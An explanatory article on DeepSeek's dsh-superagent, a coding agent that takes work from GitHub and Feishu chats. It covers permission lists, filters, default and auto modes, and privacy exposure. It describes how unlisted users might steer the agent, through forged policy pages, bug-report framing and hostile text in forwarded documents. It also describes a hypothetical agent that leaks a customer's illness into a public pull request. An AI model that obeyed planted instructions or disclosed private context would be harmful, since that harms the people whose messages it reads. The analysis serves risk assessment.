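# DeepSeek's dsh-superagent: who can give it work, and the risks of an agent that reads team chats

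## What DeepSeek released and how the agent works

dsh-superagent is a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to read a software project, change its code and run its tests with little supervision. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, released it on 31 October 2026 as an open-source research prototype. Many coding agents sit in a window on one programmer's screen and wait for instructions. This one serves a whole team: it takes requests from the places where the team already talks, works on them in the background and answers in the conversation where the request came up.

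DeepSeek's Harness team, which builds the company's agent tools, published a long design article on WeChat that Saturday evening and put the prototype's code on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing software. According to Constantin's *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* (2026), the code carries an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it if they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek had set up the Harness team earlier in the year to compete with American coding tools, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026) presents the new agent as a challenge to Anthropic's Claude Code.

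The prototype runs as an add-on for DeepSeek Harness, also known as dsh, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026). DeepSeek had released a developer preview of dsh on 13 August. A language model on its own only produces text. A harness connects it to files, a command line, web pages and programming tools, so that it can edit files and run tests. In the typical use that 杨 (2026) describes in *DeepSeek正式开源Harness*, someone gives the agent a project folder, and it finds the relevant code, changes it, runs the tests and uses any error messages to try again. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) reports that DeepSeek warned at the time of release that the preview was changing fast and that updates might break compatibility.

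### The prototype, the design and the internal version

"Super-Agent" is DeepSeek's name for a wider design, and much of what the press found striking about it does not come from the public code. DeepSeek is fairly open about this. Constantin reports that the company uses the project's README, the page that introduces the code, to describe the release as a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product". The public code differs from the version DeepSeek uses internally, and the team has not yet built some of the ideas in the article.

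The design article opens with a similar notice, in which DeepSeek says that it is discussing an architecture, not describing features of the existing Harness. *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026), on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, reprints the article in full. The article describes an internal instance that runs continuously at DeepSeek, where it reproduces and fixes bugs, responds to comments on code and helps develop the Harness. An agent therefore probably wrote some of the software underneath the public prototype.

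The best-known demonstration also comes from the internal instance. According to 爱范儿's *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026), DeepSeek configured it to watch a group chat for bug reports, try to reproduce each bug in the background and propose a fix only if it found a fairly simple one, without anyone having to address it first. This is better evidence of what DeepSeek's staff have got the design to do in their own chats, with their own settings, than of what another team will see when it first installs the public code, which by default accepts only explicit requests.

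### GitHub and Feishu

The prototype works on one GitHub repository. A repository is a project's folder of code together with the history of every change made to it. The history lets a team see who changed a line and go back to an earlier version. GitHub also stores conversations about the code, including issues. An issue is a numbered page where someone reports a fault or asks for a feature, and others reply.

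Programmers on a team usually edit a copy of the shared code and then open a pull request, a page that compares the proposed change with the existing code line by line. Colleagues comment on it, automatic tests run, and the author revises. Merging the pull request makes the change part of the shared code. Until then the proposal has no effect on that code, so it matters a great deal who merges it.

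Feishu is a workplace chat app from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It has group chats, where people can reply to a message in a separate topic. A team can connect the agent to Feishu or use it through GitHub alone. With Feishu connected, the agent also has access to conversations people have for reasons other than giving it work.

### Router, Workers and host

DeepSeek's design starts from a limit on how much agent work one person can follow. Existing agents work in sessions, which are separate conversations between a user and a model. What the model learns in one session doesn't carry over to the next, so the user has to remember which session contains what. In the design article, DeepSeek says it has observed that one person can usually keep up with only three to five active sessions. The models could do more work in parallel than that.

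DeepSeek splits the agent's work between two kinds of session. A permanent session, the Router, receives messages from people, keeps track of all the tasks and decides what becomes a new one. Each task then goes to a Worker, a separate session with a full set of tools and no other job. In a single session, tasks would queue up because the model handles one step at a time, and the details of one job would get mixed with those of another. Opening a new session for every message would be faster, but no session would have an overview, and several might answer the same person at once.

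The Router does no programming. In the text that 东方财富网 reprinted, DeepSeek says the Router may not even need command-line access and can often use a fairly light model, while the Workers should get the strongest model available. Workers never talk to people directly. They report to the Router, which replies to the team, so people see what looks like one assistant however many sessions are running.

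DeepSeek uses two methods to keep the single Router from becoming a bottleneck. First, messages that arrive while the Router is busy wait, and the model then handles them all at once. 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, reports that this cut the time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6 in DeepSeek's tests. Second, later messages about a task already under way can skip the Router and go straight to the Worker. When DeepSeek turned off this shortcut, the Router had to make about 30% more decisions.

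The same tests compared the whole design with a single session. DeepSeek simulated a workplace with about 300 messages and about 20 requests for work, and ran each arrangement five times. 钱, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI*, report that half of the tasks under the new design finished within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7. The single session needed 29.5 minutes to reach 95%. It could have called on helper sessions but didn't in any of the five runs under a neutral prompt, which may explain much of the gap. The messages were synthetic and DeepSeek did not assess the quality of the code, so the results give a team some idea of how long it would wait, but not of how often the fix would be right. The design also uses more tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge.

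The last component, the host, is the most important for questions of permission. It is the ordinary program that runs the agent, and it holds the team's lists and rules about who may ask for what. Pogorelec (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work*, reports that a message, comment or quoted document cannot widen what the agent is allowed to do, because the host enforces the limits. A well-written text can sway a language model, but the host checks a request against a list. If someone writes in the chat that the head of engineering has approved their request, the model might believe it, but the message does not add their account to the list.

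### One request from start to finish

Suppose a team sells concert tickets online. Mei, whom the team has listed as an allowed user, notices that the refund page fails on large orders. She mentions the agent by name in the team's Feishu chat and asks it to fix the page.

Her message reaches the agent as an event, or in DeepSeek's vocabulary a Trigger. The host confirms that Mei is on the list. The Router reads the message, sees that it concerns no task already in progress, and opens a new one with a Worker to carry it out. (The names Router and Worker come from the design article. Press accounts of the prototype describe the same sequence from request to task to separate session, though how closely its internals follow the article is less clear.)

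The Worker has its own session and, as TechNode reports of the prototype, its own working directory, a folder where it can edit files without disturbing another Worker's unfinished changes. It reads the refund code, reproduces the failure, finds the cause, writes a fix, runs the tests and opens a pull request on GitHub. The Worker then reports to the Router, and a reply with a link to the pull request appears in the thread where Mei first asked. She doesn't have to open another program or monitor a session.

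Her colleague Tomas reads the pull request and comments that a smaller change would do. Under the design, the Worker has subscribed to the thread, which is the series of related events around that chat topic or pull request, so it receives the comment directly and revises its code. If Tomas had asked for something quite different, such as a new payment method, the Worker could have passed the request back to the Router as a separate job. Once the team is satisfied, a person merges the pull request, unless the team has arranged for another account to do it.

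The Worker may fail to reproduce the fault, or it may find two reasonable repairs that would affect customers differently. The prototype includes a web panel that lists matters that need a human, so Mei can look there instead of checking every session.

### Saving attention, and sharing an agent

The panel follows from the aim in DeepSeek's user manual, quoted by Bloomberg, that the agent should "take as little human attention as possible" while being as useful as it can. According to 字母榜's *详解Super Agent* (2026), the prototype's documentation treats every message, notification, question and setting as a demand on the user's attention, to be removed if it is not useful enough to justify that demand. While it works, the agent is supposed to keep quiet until it has a usable result, needs a decision or cannot finish. 字母榜 contrasts this with an agent that announces it is looking into a bug, posts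 its progress ten minutes later, and half an hour after that reports that it could not reproduce the problem, having interrupted the reader three times without producing a result.

Messaging the team less often is a sensible aim, since frequent messages from a bot can be annoying. But when the agent doesn't ask a question, it makes the choice alone, and the team has fewer chances to notice when it has misunderstood something. How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do between messages.

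With a private coding assistant, the person who gives the instructions usually also watches the work and suffers the consequences if it goes wrong, so there is little doubt about whose wishes count. In a team, different people may fill these roles. Mei may ask for a change, Tomas may revise the request, and somebody else may merge the result. The agent may also read remarks from a fourth person who was only chatting about the refund page. In its design article, DeepSeek gives the example of a user who chooses one approach in a chat and then another in a GitHub comment, and the agent adjusts. That is easy enough when both messages come from the same user, but when they come from two colleagues who disagree, the agent needs some basis for deciding whom to follow, and each colleague may be unaware that the other has spoken to it.

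DeepSeek recognises at least part of this problem. Constantin reports that the company warns, in a document on the project's philosophy, that a shared agent can waste everybody's attention at once. To prevent this, DeepSeek says the agent should act only when someone asks it to or when a rule the team has written allows it. The effect of this limit depends almost entirely on what counts as a request and who can make one.

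## Who may give the agent work

Pogorelec reports that in the public prototype, a request for work normally has to come from an allowed user. Without a request, the agent can act only if a rule the team wrote beforehand covers the case. Nearly everything else people write in a busy team chat should lead to no work.

An allowed user is someone whose account the team has put on a list, such as Mei, who reported the refund fault at the ticket company. She can ask for a repair or a new feature that the team didn't foresee. Under a written rule, the agent starts work in situations the team expected, without anyone asking. For example, a team might write that the agent should investigate whenever the overnight tests fail.

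If Mei asks the agent for something silly, her colleagues know whom to talk to. It is harder to know when a rule starts the work, because the person who sent the triggering message may not have known it would start a job, and the rule may have been written months earlier. Pogorelec speaks of a rule "your team wrote", which leaves open who on the team may write or edit one. A team should probably decide this before it installs the agent, because anyone who can edit the rules can keep giving the agent work without being on the list of allowed users.

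### Opening a chat or part of GitHub

A list gets awkward when many people have small requests. The team can instead open a scope, which is a particular chat or part of GitHub, so that anyone in it can request work by mentioning the agent. Jonas works in customer support at the ticket company and is not on the list. He isn't allowed to request work in the engineers' chat, which the team has kept closed, but if the team opens the support chat, he can request it there much as Mei does.

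Whoever controls membership of an opened chat in effect controls who can use the agent. A manager who adds a contractor to the support chat so that she can see the holiday rota may not realize that this also lets her request code changes. The group can be far larger on GitHub, where anyone with an account can normally comment on a public project's issues. A team that opened those issues would be taking requests from strangers. Some open-source projects might want this, since they already take bug reports that way, but they would have to pay for the tokens.

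The requirement to mention the agent still helps. Jonas has to type its name, so he presumably knows he is asking a machine to do something. A remark he makes to a colleague in the same chat doesn't count as a request just because the team has opened the chat.

### What the host checks

The host, not the model, enforces the lists and rules, so no message, comment or quoted document can extend anyone's permissions. According to 李's account of DeepSeek's design article, ordinary code checks where an event came from, which group it belongs to and whether the user or bot is on a list, without considering the message's wording.

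Suppose Jonas pastes a page headed "New engineering policy" into the engineers' chat. According to the page, support staff may now assign work to the agent. Even if the page is genuine, the agent can't take work from Jonas until someone changes the settings. This is a nuisance when the policy really changes, but it also prevents a forged page from giving him permission.

The check has limits. It recognises accounts, not people, so anyone who gets into Mei's Feishu account can ask for whatever Mei can. Mei can also pass on other people's requests. If she mentions the agent and writes "please do what Jonas suggested above", she has made an explicit request, although the idea and most of the words are his. That seems right, since she has taken responsibility for it. It is more worrying when she forwards a ten-page document that she has only skimmed. The document gives nobody new permissions,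 but its text becomes part of an accepted task, and any hostile instructions in it are a separate danger.

Written rules are harder to enforce than lists. A program can check whether an account is on a list, but applying a rule such as "investigate bug reports" requires judging whether a message is a bug report, and in DeepSeek's design a language model does this. A message can't change the rule, but it can affect the model's judgement of whether the rule applies. If Jonas learns that the agent investigates bug reports, he can describe the feature he wants as a fault ("the refund page is broken, it doesn't let me export to Excel") and may well get it, even if the host enforces every list correctly.

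### The code filter and the model filter

The design article describes how an event becomes a task. Most chat messages need nothing from an agent, and calling a large model for each one would be slow and expensive. DeepSeek uses ordinary code to handle the clear cases quickly by a fixed procedure, and a slower, more flexible language model to handle the rest. This kind of split is standard in computer systems.

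The code filter gives each source one of three settings: the agent responds only to explicit requests from that source, treats its events as candidates, or ignores it. The ticket company might choose "explicit requests only" for the engineers' chat, "candidate" for the chat where staff report faults, and "ignore" for the chat about lunch. Bots can have their own settings, so the agent can consider messages from the bot that posts test results and ignore the one that posts birthdays.

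The model filter then compares each remaining candidate with policies that the team has written in plain language, and uses the surrounding conversation to decide whether the agent should act. The team can add a policy or switch one off by editing the prompt. According to 字母榜, the model has to judge, for example, whether someone is just grumbling or there is a real problem to deal with. DeepSeek leaves this to a model because no fixed rule could do it reliably. Only an event that passes both filters becomes a task.

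The code filter can make mistakes because it doesn't interpret the content of messages. If someone writes in the lunch chat that the payment page has been down for ten minutes, the filter discards the message. Its settings can also go out of date, for instance when a social chat gradually becomes the place where people report faults. A trusted bot may also pass on text from people who aren't trusted. If the company's support bot forwards customers' complaints into a chat, the filter checks that the bot is on its list, even though customers wrote the text. But the filter treats the same message the same way every time, so once somebody notices a mistake, they can correct the setting.

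The model filter makes less predictable mistakes. It may take a joke for a request ("let's just delete refunds, that'll fix it"), or miss a real fault because the engineer who found it only wrote "huh, odd". It may also see too little of the conversation. To limit how much the model reads at once, the design article suggests attaching only short pieces of related material to an event, such as the first 50 characters of a text, the neighbouring messages and the message it replies to. It also suggests cutting off long content and letting the model fetch the rest if needed. If Mei writes three paragraphs about a bug and ends with "but nobody touch this before Thursday's release", the model may see that warning only if it fetches the rest. In busy periods, queued events reach the Router's model together, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this works only up to the number of events a model can handle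 accurately in one turn.

The code filter can prevent many unwanted tasks even though it can't understand messages. In DeepSeek's simulated workplace, about 20 of 300 messages were requests for work. Suppose a model judged all 300 and wrongly accepted 5% of the other 280. The agent would start 14 unwanted tasks, compared with about 20 real requests. If the code filter first removed 200 of the 280, the same model would wrongly accept only 4. But real requests would also have to pass both filters. If each filter lets through 90% of the real requests that reach it, about 81% get through both. These percentages are invented, and the headline results of DeepSeek's tests don't provide measured ones because they cover speed and token use.

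Whether it is worse for the agent to miss a request or to start an unwanted task depends on the team. A missed request usually does little harm, because the person can mention the agent and ask again. An unwanted task uses tokens and may end in a pull request that someone has to read. But a team that relies on the agent to notice faults may stop looking for them, and then a missed report could do much more harm.

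### Default mode and auto mode

The public prototype has a cautious answer to these uncertainties. In default mode, which applies until the team changes it, the agent assesses requests that aren't explicit and records the ones it would have accepted, but accepts none of them. Pogorelec's examples are a message not addressed to the agent, a message from a bot, and a follow-up from someone who isn't on the list. In auto mode the agent may accept such requests and start work. Explicit requests, such as a mention by an allowed user, work in both modes. (Auto mode in Claude Code is something else: as Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* explains, a second model there reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.)

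Written rules therefore have much less effect in default mode than a team might expect. Suppose the ticket company writes a rule that the agent should investigate bug reports, but leaves the mode unchanged. If someone reports a bug without mentioning the agent, then according to Pogorelec the agent will only note that it would have taken the job. Whoever wrote the rule hoping for repairs may conclude that the software is broken.

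The advice to users is to switch to auto after reviewing these records. This is a sensible procedure, similar to what programmers call a dry run, in which a program lists what it would do without doing it. Mei can go through the list, find that the agent would have taken the joke about deleting refunds seriously, and rewrite the rule before the mistake costs anything. (The records also hold pieces of her colleagues' conversations, which raises a privacy question.)

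Mei should be careful about how much she concludes from a list with no mistakes. The advice, as Pogorelec reports it, doesn't specify how many records to check or what error rate is acceptable. If Mei reads 40 recorded decisions and agrees with all of them, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be about 7%. At that rate, 40 correct decisions in a row would happen by luck one time in twenty, assuming that the decisions are independent and future messages resemble past ones. With 300 correct decisions, the possible error rate falls to about 1%. A small team may need months to collect that many, and if it rewrites a rule during that time, the earlier decisions are no longer good evidence about the new wording.

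The records also seem better at revealing requests that the agent would wrongly accept than ones it would wrongly ignore. They contain the requests it would have accepted, so a real bug report that the model took for grumbling would not be among them. Somebody has to read the original chat to find those. The records also don't show how the work would have turned out. 字母榜 compares the gradual granting of freedom to taking on a new employee, who first writes a plan for someone else to check and gets more independence once he has shown that he understands the job. Default mode covers only part of that trial period, because the team sees which jobs the agent would have picked up but doesn't see its plans or its work.

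The team can judge the agent's work by how it handles explicit requests, which it carries out from the first day. These are probably the easier cases. When Mei asks for a repair, she usually describes the fault and what she wants instead, but a complaint the agent reads in a chat may include neither.

### The "quietly reproduce and fix" policy

DeepSeek's example of a written rule is "quietly reproduce and fix", the policy behind its internal demonstration of an agent that repairs bugs without being asked. 爱范儿 reports that the policy covers discussions of how to change the software as well as bug reports. If a message passes the code filter and the model decides that it fits the policy, the Router gives the job to a Worker. If the Worker can confirm the problem and finds a fairly simple solution, it opens a pull request for a developer to review; otherwise, the agent stays silent.

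The policy lets the agent use computing time, run the software to reproduce the fault, and write and test a change before any person makes a decision. Putting the change into the shared code has to wait for a reviewer. DeepSeek compares this to speculative execution, in which a processor computes results that may not be needed and discards those that aren't. The comparison explains the economics well, since computing time costs less than a programmer's time. It fits less well when the agent's work has side effects. Processors are designed so that a discarded guess doesn't change the program's results, but a Worker's test can have effects that nobody can undo, for example if it runs against the company's real payment service.

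Much also depends on what counts as "fairly simple". The model decides this, and a one-line change can be simple to write and still affect every customer. The agent's silence can also lead to duplicated work. If the agent spends an hour on a bug and cannot reproduce it, the policy keeps it from telling an engineer who is about to spend an hour on the same bug, though she might find that useful. She and the agent may also fix the same bug at the same time. In DeepSeek's example, the agent had already submitted its pull request while team members were still discussing in the chat what to do. That speed is appealing, but such a discussion could also have ended in a decision to leave the code alone.

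A policy like "quietly reproduce and fix" lets more people give the agent work than opening a chat does. In an opened chat, people still have to mention the agent. Under this policy, anyone whose messages pass the filters can start a task, including people who have forgotten that the agent is there.

DeepSeek's internal version works this way in one chat, under a policy that its developers wrote for their own colleagues. If a team installs the public prototype and reports a bug in the same way, the agent by default only records the message. Constantin paraphrases Bloomberg as describing an agent that suggests solutions "without being summoned", which fits the internal version much better than the public default. Because the two versions differ, the prototype might not do the same even in auto mode with the same policy.

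### Who can steer a running task

Changing a task that is already under way can matter as much as starting one. Once a Worker has subscribed to a thread, later messages there go straight to it. The Router can still observe them, but it assigns only events that no Worker has subscribed to. A Worker that receives something beyond its task can hand it back or unsubscribe.

This is efficient, but it removes a check. The Router considered whether Mei's request should become a task when it arrived. Tomas's comment on the resulting pull request goes to the Worker as part of a job already under way, and the Worker itself decides whether the comment belongs to that job. A small correction can look similar to a complete change of plan. For example, "Use the existing payment function instead" might save ten lines of code or change how every refund works.

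The code filter still comes first, because the design routes only events that have passed the filters. So the settings decide who can steer the agent's work as well as who can start it. In the public prototype, if Tomas isn't on the list, his comment is treated as an unlisted person's follow-up. In default mode the agent at most records it and doesn't act on it, even if Tomas is a longtime reviewer whose approval the change needs. A team that wants its reviewers to correct the agent should therefore put them on the list, or open the part of GitHub where they review. Pogorelec's wording suggests that a follow-up from a listed person counts as explicit, though it might be wise for that person to mention the agent anyway.

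Subscriptions can also overlap, since one Worker may follow several threads and several Workers may follow the same one. A comment on a pull request can therefore reach two Workers with different tasks, and each may treat it as a request to respond to. DeepSeek presents this as an advantage because Workers whose jobs conflict in a pull request all receive the same notices and can try to resolve the conflict themselves. But someone commenting in one place may also be steering work that began in another, at the request of a colleague they have never spoken to. The list doesn't help much if two people on it want different things, since it entitles both to ask and gives neither priority.

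An agent may also be slow to respond to new instructions. Usually, a model that has started a long operation, such as a full set of tests, waits for the result and may not respond until it arrives. DeepSeek has developed a way to run long operations in the background, so that a user can redirect or stop a task partway through. 爱范儿 reports that DeepSeek Harness includes this feature but doesn't turn it on by default. Unless the feature is on in the prototype or the team turns it on, the agent may finish what it was doing before it responds when Mei writes "stop".

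### The same rules applied to seven messages

Suppose the ticket company has installed the public prototype and connected it to Feishu. Mei is on the list, but Jonas and Tomas are not. The company has written a rule that the agent should investigate bug reports. "Unstated" means that the published accounts don't give the outcome, and the words after it are an inference from the rules.

| Message | Default mode | Auto mode |
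|---|---|---|
| Mei mentions the agent and asks it to fix the refund page | Accepted | Accepted |
| Mei writes "refunds fail on large orders" and mentions nobody | Assessed, and recorded if the agent would have taken it; not accepted | Unstated; probably accepted, because the rule covers it |
| Jonas mentions the agent in the closed engineers' chat and asks for a new export button | Unstated; almost certainly not accepted | Unstated; probably not accepted, because no rule covers it |
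| Jonas mentions the agent in the closed engineers' chat and reports a bug | Unstated; almost certainly not accepted | Unstated; perhaps accepted under the rule |
| Jonas mentions the agent in the opened support chat | Unstated for this mode; probably accepted, because anyone there may ask | Unstated for this mode; probably accepted |
| A bot posts that a test has failed | Assessed, and recorded if the agent would have taken it; not accepted | Unstated; depends on whether the rule covers bots' reports |
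| Tomas comments on the agent's pull request without mentioning it | Assessed, and recorded if the agent would have taken it; not accepted | Unstated; perhaps accepted and sent to the Worker |

Jonas has no right to ask for work in the closed chat, and in default mode the agent does none for him, however the rules are read. It is unclear whether the agent would politely refuse or not answer at all. If it doesn't answer, he might reasonably suppose that it is working on his bug. In auto mode the agent might fix the bug anyway, because the rule about bug reports doesn't depend on who sends them. The company can prevent this by stating in the rule whose reports count.

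In default mode, Jonas can probably give the agent work from the support chat by typing its name, while the agent does not act on Mei's bug report in the engineers' chat because she forgot to type it. The company may find this odd, but it is easy to explain to new staff. The outcomes in auto mode are harder to predict from the published rules. Since the code is public, the simplest way to find out is to post these seven messages in a test chat connected to a repository that nobody needs.

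## What the agent reads in team chats, and what that exposes

The lists and rules limit who can give the agent work, but they don't limit whose messages it reads. Jonas can't assign it anything in the engineers' chat, yet a model may still read his messages there if the team lets the agent follow that chat. In default mode, some of those messages may also end up in the records that Pogorelec describes.

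Default mode therefore limits what the agent works on much more than what it reads. When Mei switches to auto mode, the agent acts on more messages, but it was probably reading them already. If she tells her colleagues that the agent does nothing until somebody asks, they may well conclude that it ignores the rest of the conversation.

### The path of one message

Suppose Jonas writes in the engineers' chat that refunds fail on orders of more than 200 tickets, and doesn't mention the agent. Feishu's developer platform lets a company choose whether an app receives all group messages or only those that mention it, and classes the permission to receive all of them as sensitive. Without that permission, the agent could hardly assess Jonas's message. So whoever connects the agent to Feishu makes the first decision about privacy, perhaps before the team has written any rules.

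The host then applies the code filter. If the team has set the chat to "ignore", the host drops the message, and in DeepSeek's design no model reads it. If the chat is a candidate source, a model judges the message together with attached neighbouring messages. 李 explains that attaching them saves the model from having to look them up. But a colleague's words may then reach the model only because she wrote just before Jonas did.

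The same could happen in a chat set to "explicit requests only". When Mei mentions the agent there, the design would attach neighbouring messages to her request, including some from people who have never spoken to the agent. The setting only limits which messages can start a task, so the model can still read the others.

The Router can observe every message that passes the filters, even one that goes straight to a Worker. In the text that 东方财富网 reprinted, DeepSeek describes the Router as the system's global memory, which collects information and decisions from all tasks. That is far too much to fit in a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so the system stores most of it outside the window and lets the model look it up. Every event, thread and Worker session has an identifier, and each comes with the identifiers of closely related items. From a new message,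 the model can open the thread it belongs to, find the session that worked on that thread, and from there reach the review of a different pull request. If Mei asks in Feishu about "that refund thing from the spring", the agent can find the work even if most of it took place on GitHub.

雷峰网's *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent* (2026) gives the best evidence of how much of this the public prototype does. Its testers read the source code module by module and ran the prototype on a small private project. They found the Router (which the prototype calls the main session), the Workers, both filters, the subscriptions and support for several channels. The prototype also gives events identifiers, which one user's fix relies on to discard duplicates. The figures in the design article may not apply to the prototype, so a team should check in the code how many neighbouring messages it attaches and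 how far back it can trace a task.

The testers also found, by accident, that the agent may have read a message even if it doesn't reply. They opened five GitHub issues within six seconds, each mentioning the agent and reporting one bug. Three minutes later the agent hadn't replied or started a Worker, but the prototype's database showed that it had read all five. The cause was a timing fault. The prototype fetched notifications once a minute and skipped any issue created before the previous round began, while GitHub's notifications arrived about 20 seconds late. When the testers mentioned the agent again in comments, it accepted all five tasks. This happened on GitHub, not in Feishu, but someone who gets no answer in a chat also can't tell whether the agent never received the message, read it and dropped it, or read it and recorded it.

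### Memory across chats

Connecting messages that people wrote at different times, in different places and for different readers is a larger privacy problem than reading one message about refunds, which is not very intrusive.

虎嗅网's opinion piece *一个“同意”按钮，装不下 Agent 时代的全部风险* (2026) makes this point about agents in general by comparing them to phone apps. People once objected when an app wanted their contact list, which is only a set of names. An agent that reads group chats and work documents can see what is going on between those people, such as which customer is pressing for a lower price, which project will be late, and which colleague may be about to leave. The piece appeared two months before DeepSeek's release and concerns agents with wider access than the prototype, which connects only to GitHub and Feishu. But a support chat and an engineers' chat can already contain much of this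 information.

In practice, old chat messages have some privacy because people rarely go back to them. Suppose Tomas explained in March that a review was late because he had hospital tests. His colleagues read the message and forgot the details. Any of them could find it again, but they would need a reason to search. If somebody asks the agent in November why that review took so long, the agent can follow the links to the old thread and mention the hospital tests, perhaps to people who joined the company in the summer.

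This helps Mei find her own task, since she doesn't have to work out which session contains it. Tomas would be better off if some sessions did not contain his explanation and he could find out which ones did.

Some features of the design help limit this exposure. Each Worker has its own context, so the one that repairs the refund page doesn't start with everything the team has discussed. However, the Router writes the Worker's task description after reading the chat, and could include details from it. DeepSeek also considers splitting the Router into several sessions when there is too much work for one, with the drawback that they would lose shared memory. A team could choose a similar separation to limit exposure, running one installation for support staff and another for engineers, with no shared memory.

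雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek's design article lists security, privacy and the boundaries between the contexts of several instances as open problems. The prototype has only one Router and one instance, so the testers couldn't examine those boundaries.

### Which models read the text, and who keeps it

Connecting the agent to Feishu creates new copies of messages in the host, at the company that supplies the model, and on GitHub if the agent repeats something there. It gives ByteDance nothing new, since Feishu already holds the messages.

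The host runs wherever the team installs it. Kanaries' *How to Use DeepSeek Harness* (2026) describes a setup in which DeepSeek Harness starts a small web server on the user's own computer. The prototype is an add-on for the Harness, so its database is probably on that computer too, unless the team has arranged something else. 爱范儿 reports that DeepSeek's wider design instead puts the agent's main program in the cloud and its session state in a database, while the code and files can stay on the user's device. 雷峰网 found that the prototype lacks this separation.

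A model has to read code to change it and read a chat message to judge it. If the model runs on someone else's servers, that text is sent there, even when the files stay on the team's machine.

DeepSeek's developer preview page lists models, sessions and storage among the parts of the Harness that users can swap. According to Kanaries, users usually connect a model by pasting in an API key, a code that identifies their account with a model provider. 雷峰网's testers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the Workers and V4.1-Flash for the Router, and paid 3.99 yuan for the model calls, which suggests that they used a hosted service. Since users can swap models, a team should also be able to connect one that runs on its own servers, though the team would have to test whether the prototype works well with that model.

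Running a strong model in-house is expensive. 虎嗅网 cites the servers, maintenance and audits, and expects that small companies will mostly stay with cloud services. A cheaper option may be to run a small model on the team's own machine as the Router, which filters and routes messages, and send only accepted tasks to a stronger model elsewhere. The Router can often manage with a light model, and 雷峰网's test shows that the Router and Workers can use different models. Because the Router reads much more of the team's conversation than any Worker does, the hosted model would receive the bug reports but much less of the chat around them. This would only work if the small model could classify messages reliably and the Router left private details out of the task descriptions.

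If the agent uses DeepSeek's hosted models, the text goes to DeepSeek. In its February 2025 privacy policy, the company said it collects the text users enter, stores personal data in China and may use such data to train and improve its models. DeepSeek wrote that policy mainly for chatbot users, and companies often revise such documents. A team should therefore read the API terms in force on the day it connects the agent, particularly to check how long DeepSeek keeps the text and whether it uses the text for training.

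These terms are also written as if the person who sends the text had agreed to them. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot has at least chosen to do so. In a team chat, Mei's company accepts the terms, but the provider receives messages from Jonas, who only wrote to his colleagues and may never have heard of the terms.

Running the model on the company's own servers keeps the chats from an outside provider, but not from the employer. 虎嗅网 points out that a local agent can still record what staff do across several programs, and that a company might use those records to reconsider what each job is worth. The prototype's records are meant for checking the agent's judgement, but they also show who reported what, and when. A manager could use them to help compare how many faults each engineer had caused.

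Pogorelec describes what goes into the records of requests the agent would have accepted, but not how long they are kept or who can open them. Recalling a message in Feishu removes it from the chat, but a copy may survive in the host's database, in a Worker's session or with the model provider. A team that installs the prototype will have to check the code and the provider's terms to learn how data is retained and deleted, and may also have to write its own clean-up procedure. New members of a chat may see a bot in the group's settings but not realise that it receives every message. The team can pin a notice to the chat explaining what the agent reads and where the text goes.

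### A customer's illness in a pull request

In this hypothetical case, the ticket company has opened its support chat to the agent. The company's repository is public, as is common for open-source software. Ines writes in the chat: "Daniel Brandt again. He's starting chemotherapy, that's why he cancelled, so please go easy on him." Right after that, her colleague Jonas mentions the agent and writes that refunds fail on orders of more than 200 tickets.

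Her remark is considerate and appropriate in that chat. It is also a neighbouring message, so under the design it may go to the model with Jonas's request. The Router passes the job to a Worker and includes the remark as background. The Worker fixes the fault correctly and opens a pull request. To explain why the change is needed, as a careful programmer would, it writes that a customer, Daniel Brandt, could not get a refund for 240 tickets after cancelling because of chemotherapy.

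Nobody has broken an access rule, and the code may be excellent. Jonas was allowed to ask, the agent was allowed to read the chat, and opening a pull request was its job.

Requiring a person to approve the merge gives little protection, because a pull request in a public repository is public as soon as the agent opens it. GitHub also emails its contents to people who follow the repository. Tomas might notice the sentence ten minutes later and delete it, but he can't delete the emails, and GitHub keeps earlier versions of an edited description until somebody removes them too. If the Worker has also put the name into a test file, the name becomes part of the project's history, which other people may already have copied.

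A less obvious version seems more likely to deserve attention in practice. The agent might leave out the illness but name a test after the customer, or copy his real order number into the test data because it reproduces the fault exactly. A reviewer checking the refund calculation could easily miss either detail.

### Experiments on what models pass on

Researchers who study such leaks often start from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", which holds that whether it is right to pass on information depends on the setting in which somebody shared it. Brandt can tell the support staff about his treatment, and Ines can tell Jonas, but neither of them expects it to reach strangers on GitHub. An agent that works across several settings has to follow the expectations of each, although people rarely write them down.

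*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested whether models with long-term memory share only the personal details a task requires. The researchers invented users with more than 100 personal details each and had models carry out various tasks for them. Each task required some details and made others inappropriate to share. A loan application, for example, requires a person's income but usually not the fact that they are divorced. The worst models revealed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% on a single task, but 9.6% after 40 tasks. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because the model leaked different details on different runs. Telling the models to respect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

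In *MAGPIE*, Juneja and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 tasks that required agents to work together. Each agent held private information that mattered to the outcome, so it couldn't just stay silent. No agent was trying to trick another. Even when explicitly told to keep the information private, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%.

These numbers don't predict what dsh-superagent would do, because both studies used models now more than a year old and scenarios filled with secrets, while most messages in a bug chat contain none. But the way leaks accumulated in *CIMemories* is worrying for an agent that runs all year. If it opens ten pull requests a week and just one in a hundred includes something it shouldn't, that makes about five leaks a year. Both studies also give a team reason to doubt that a prompt line such as "never mention customers" would be enough.

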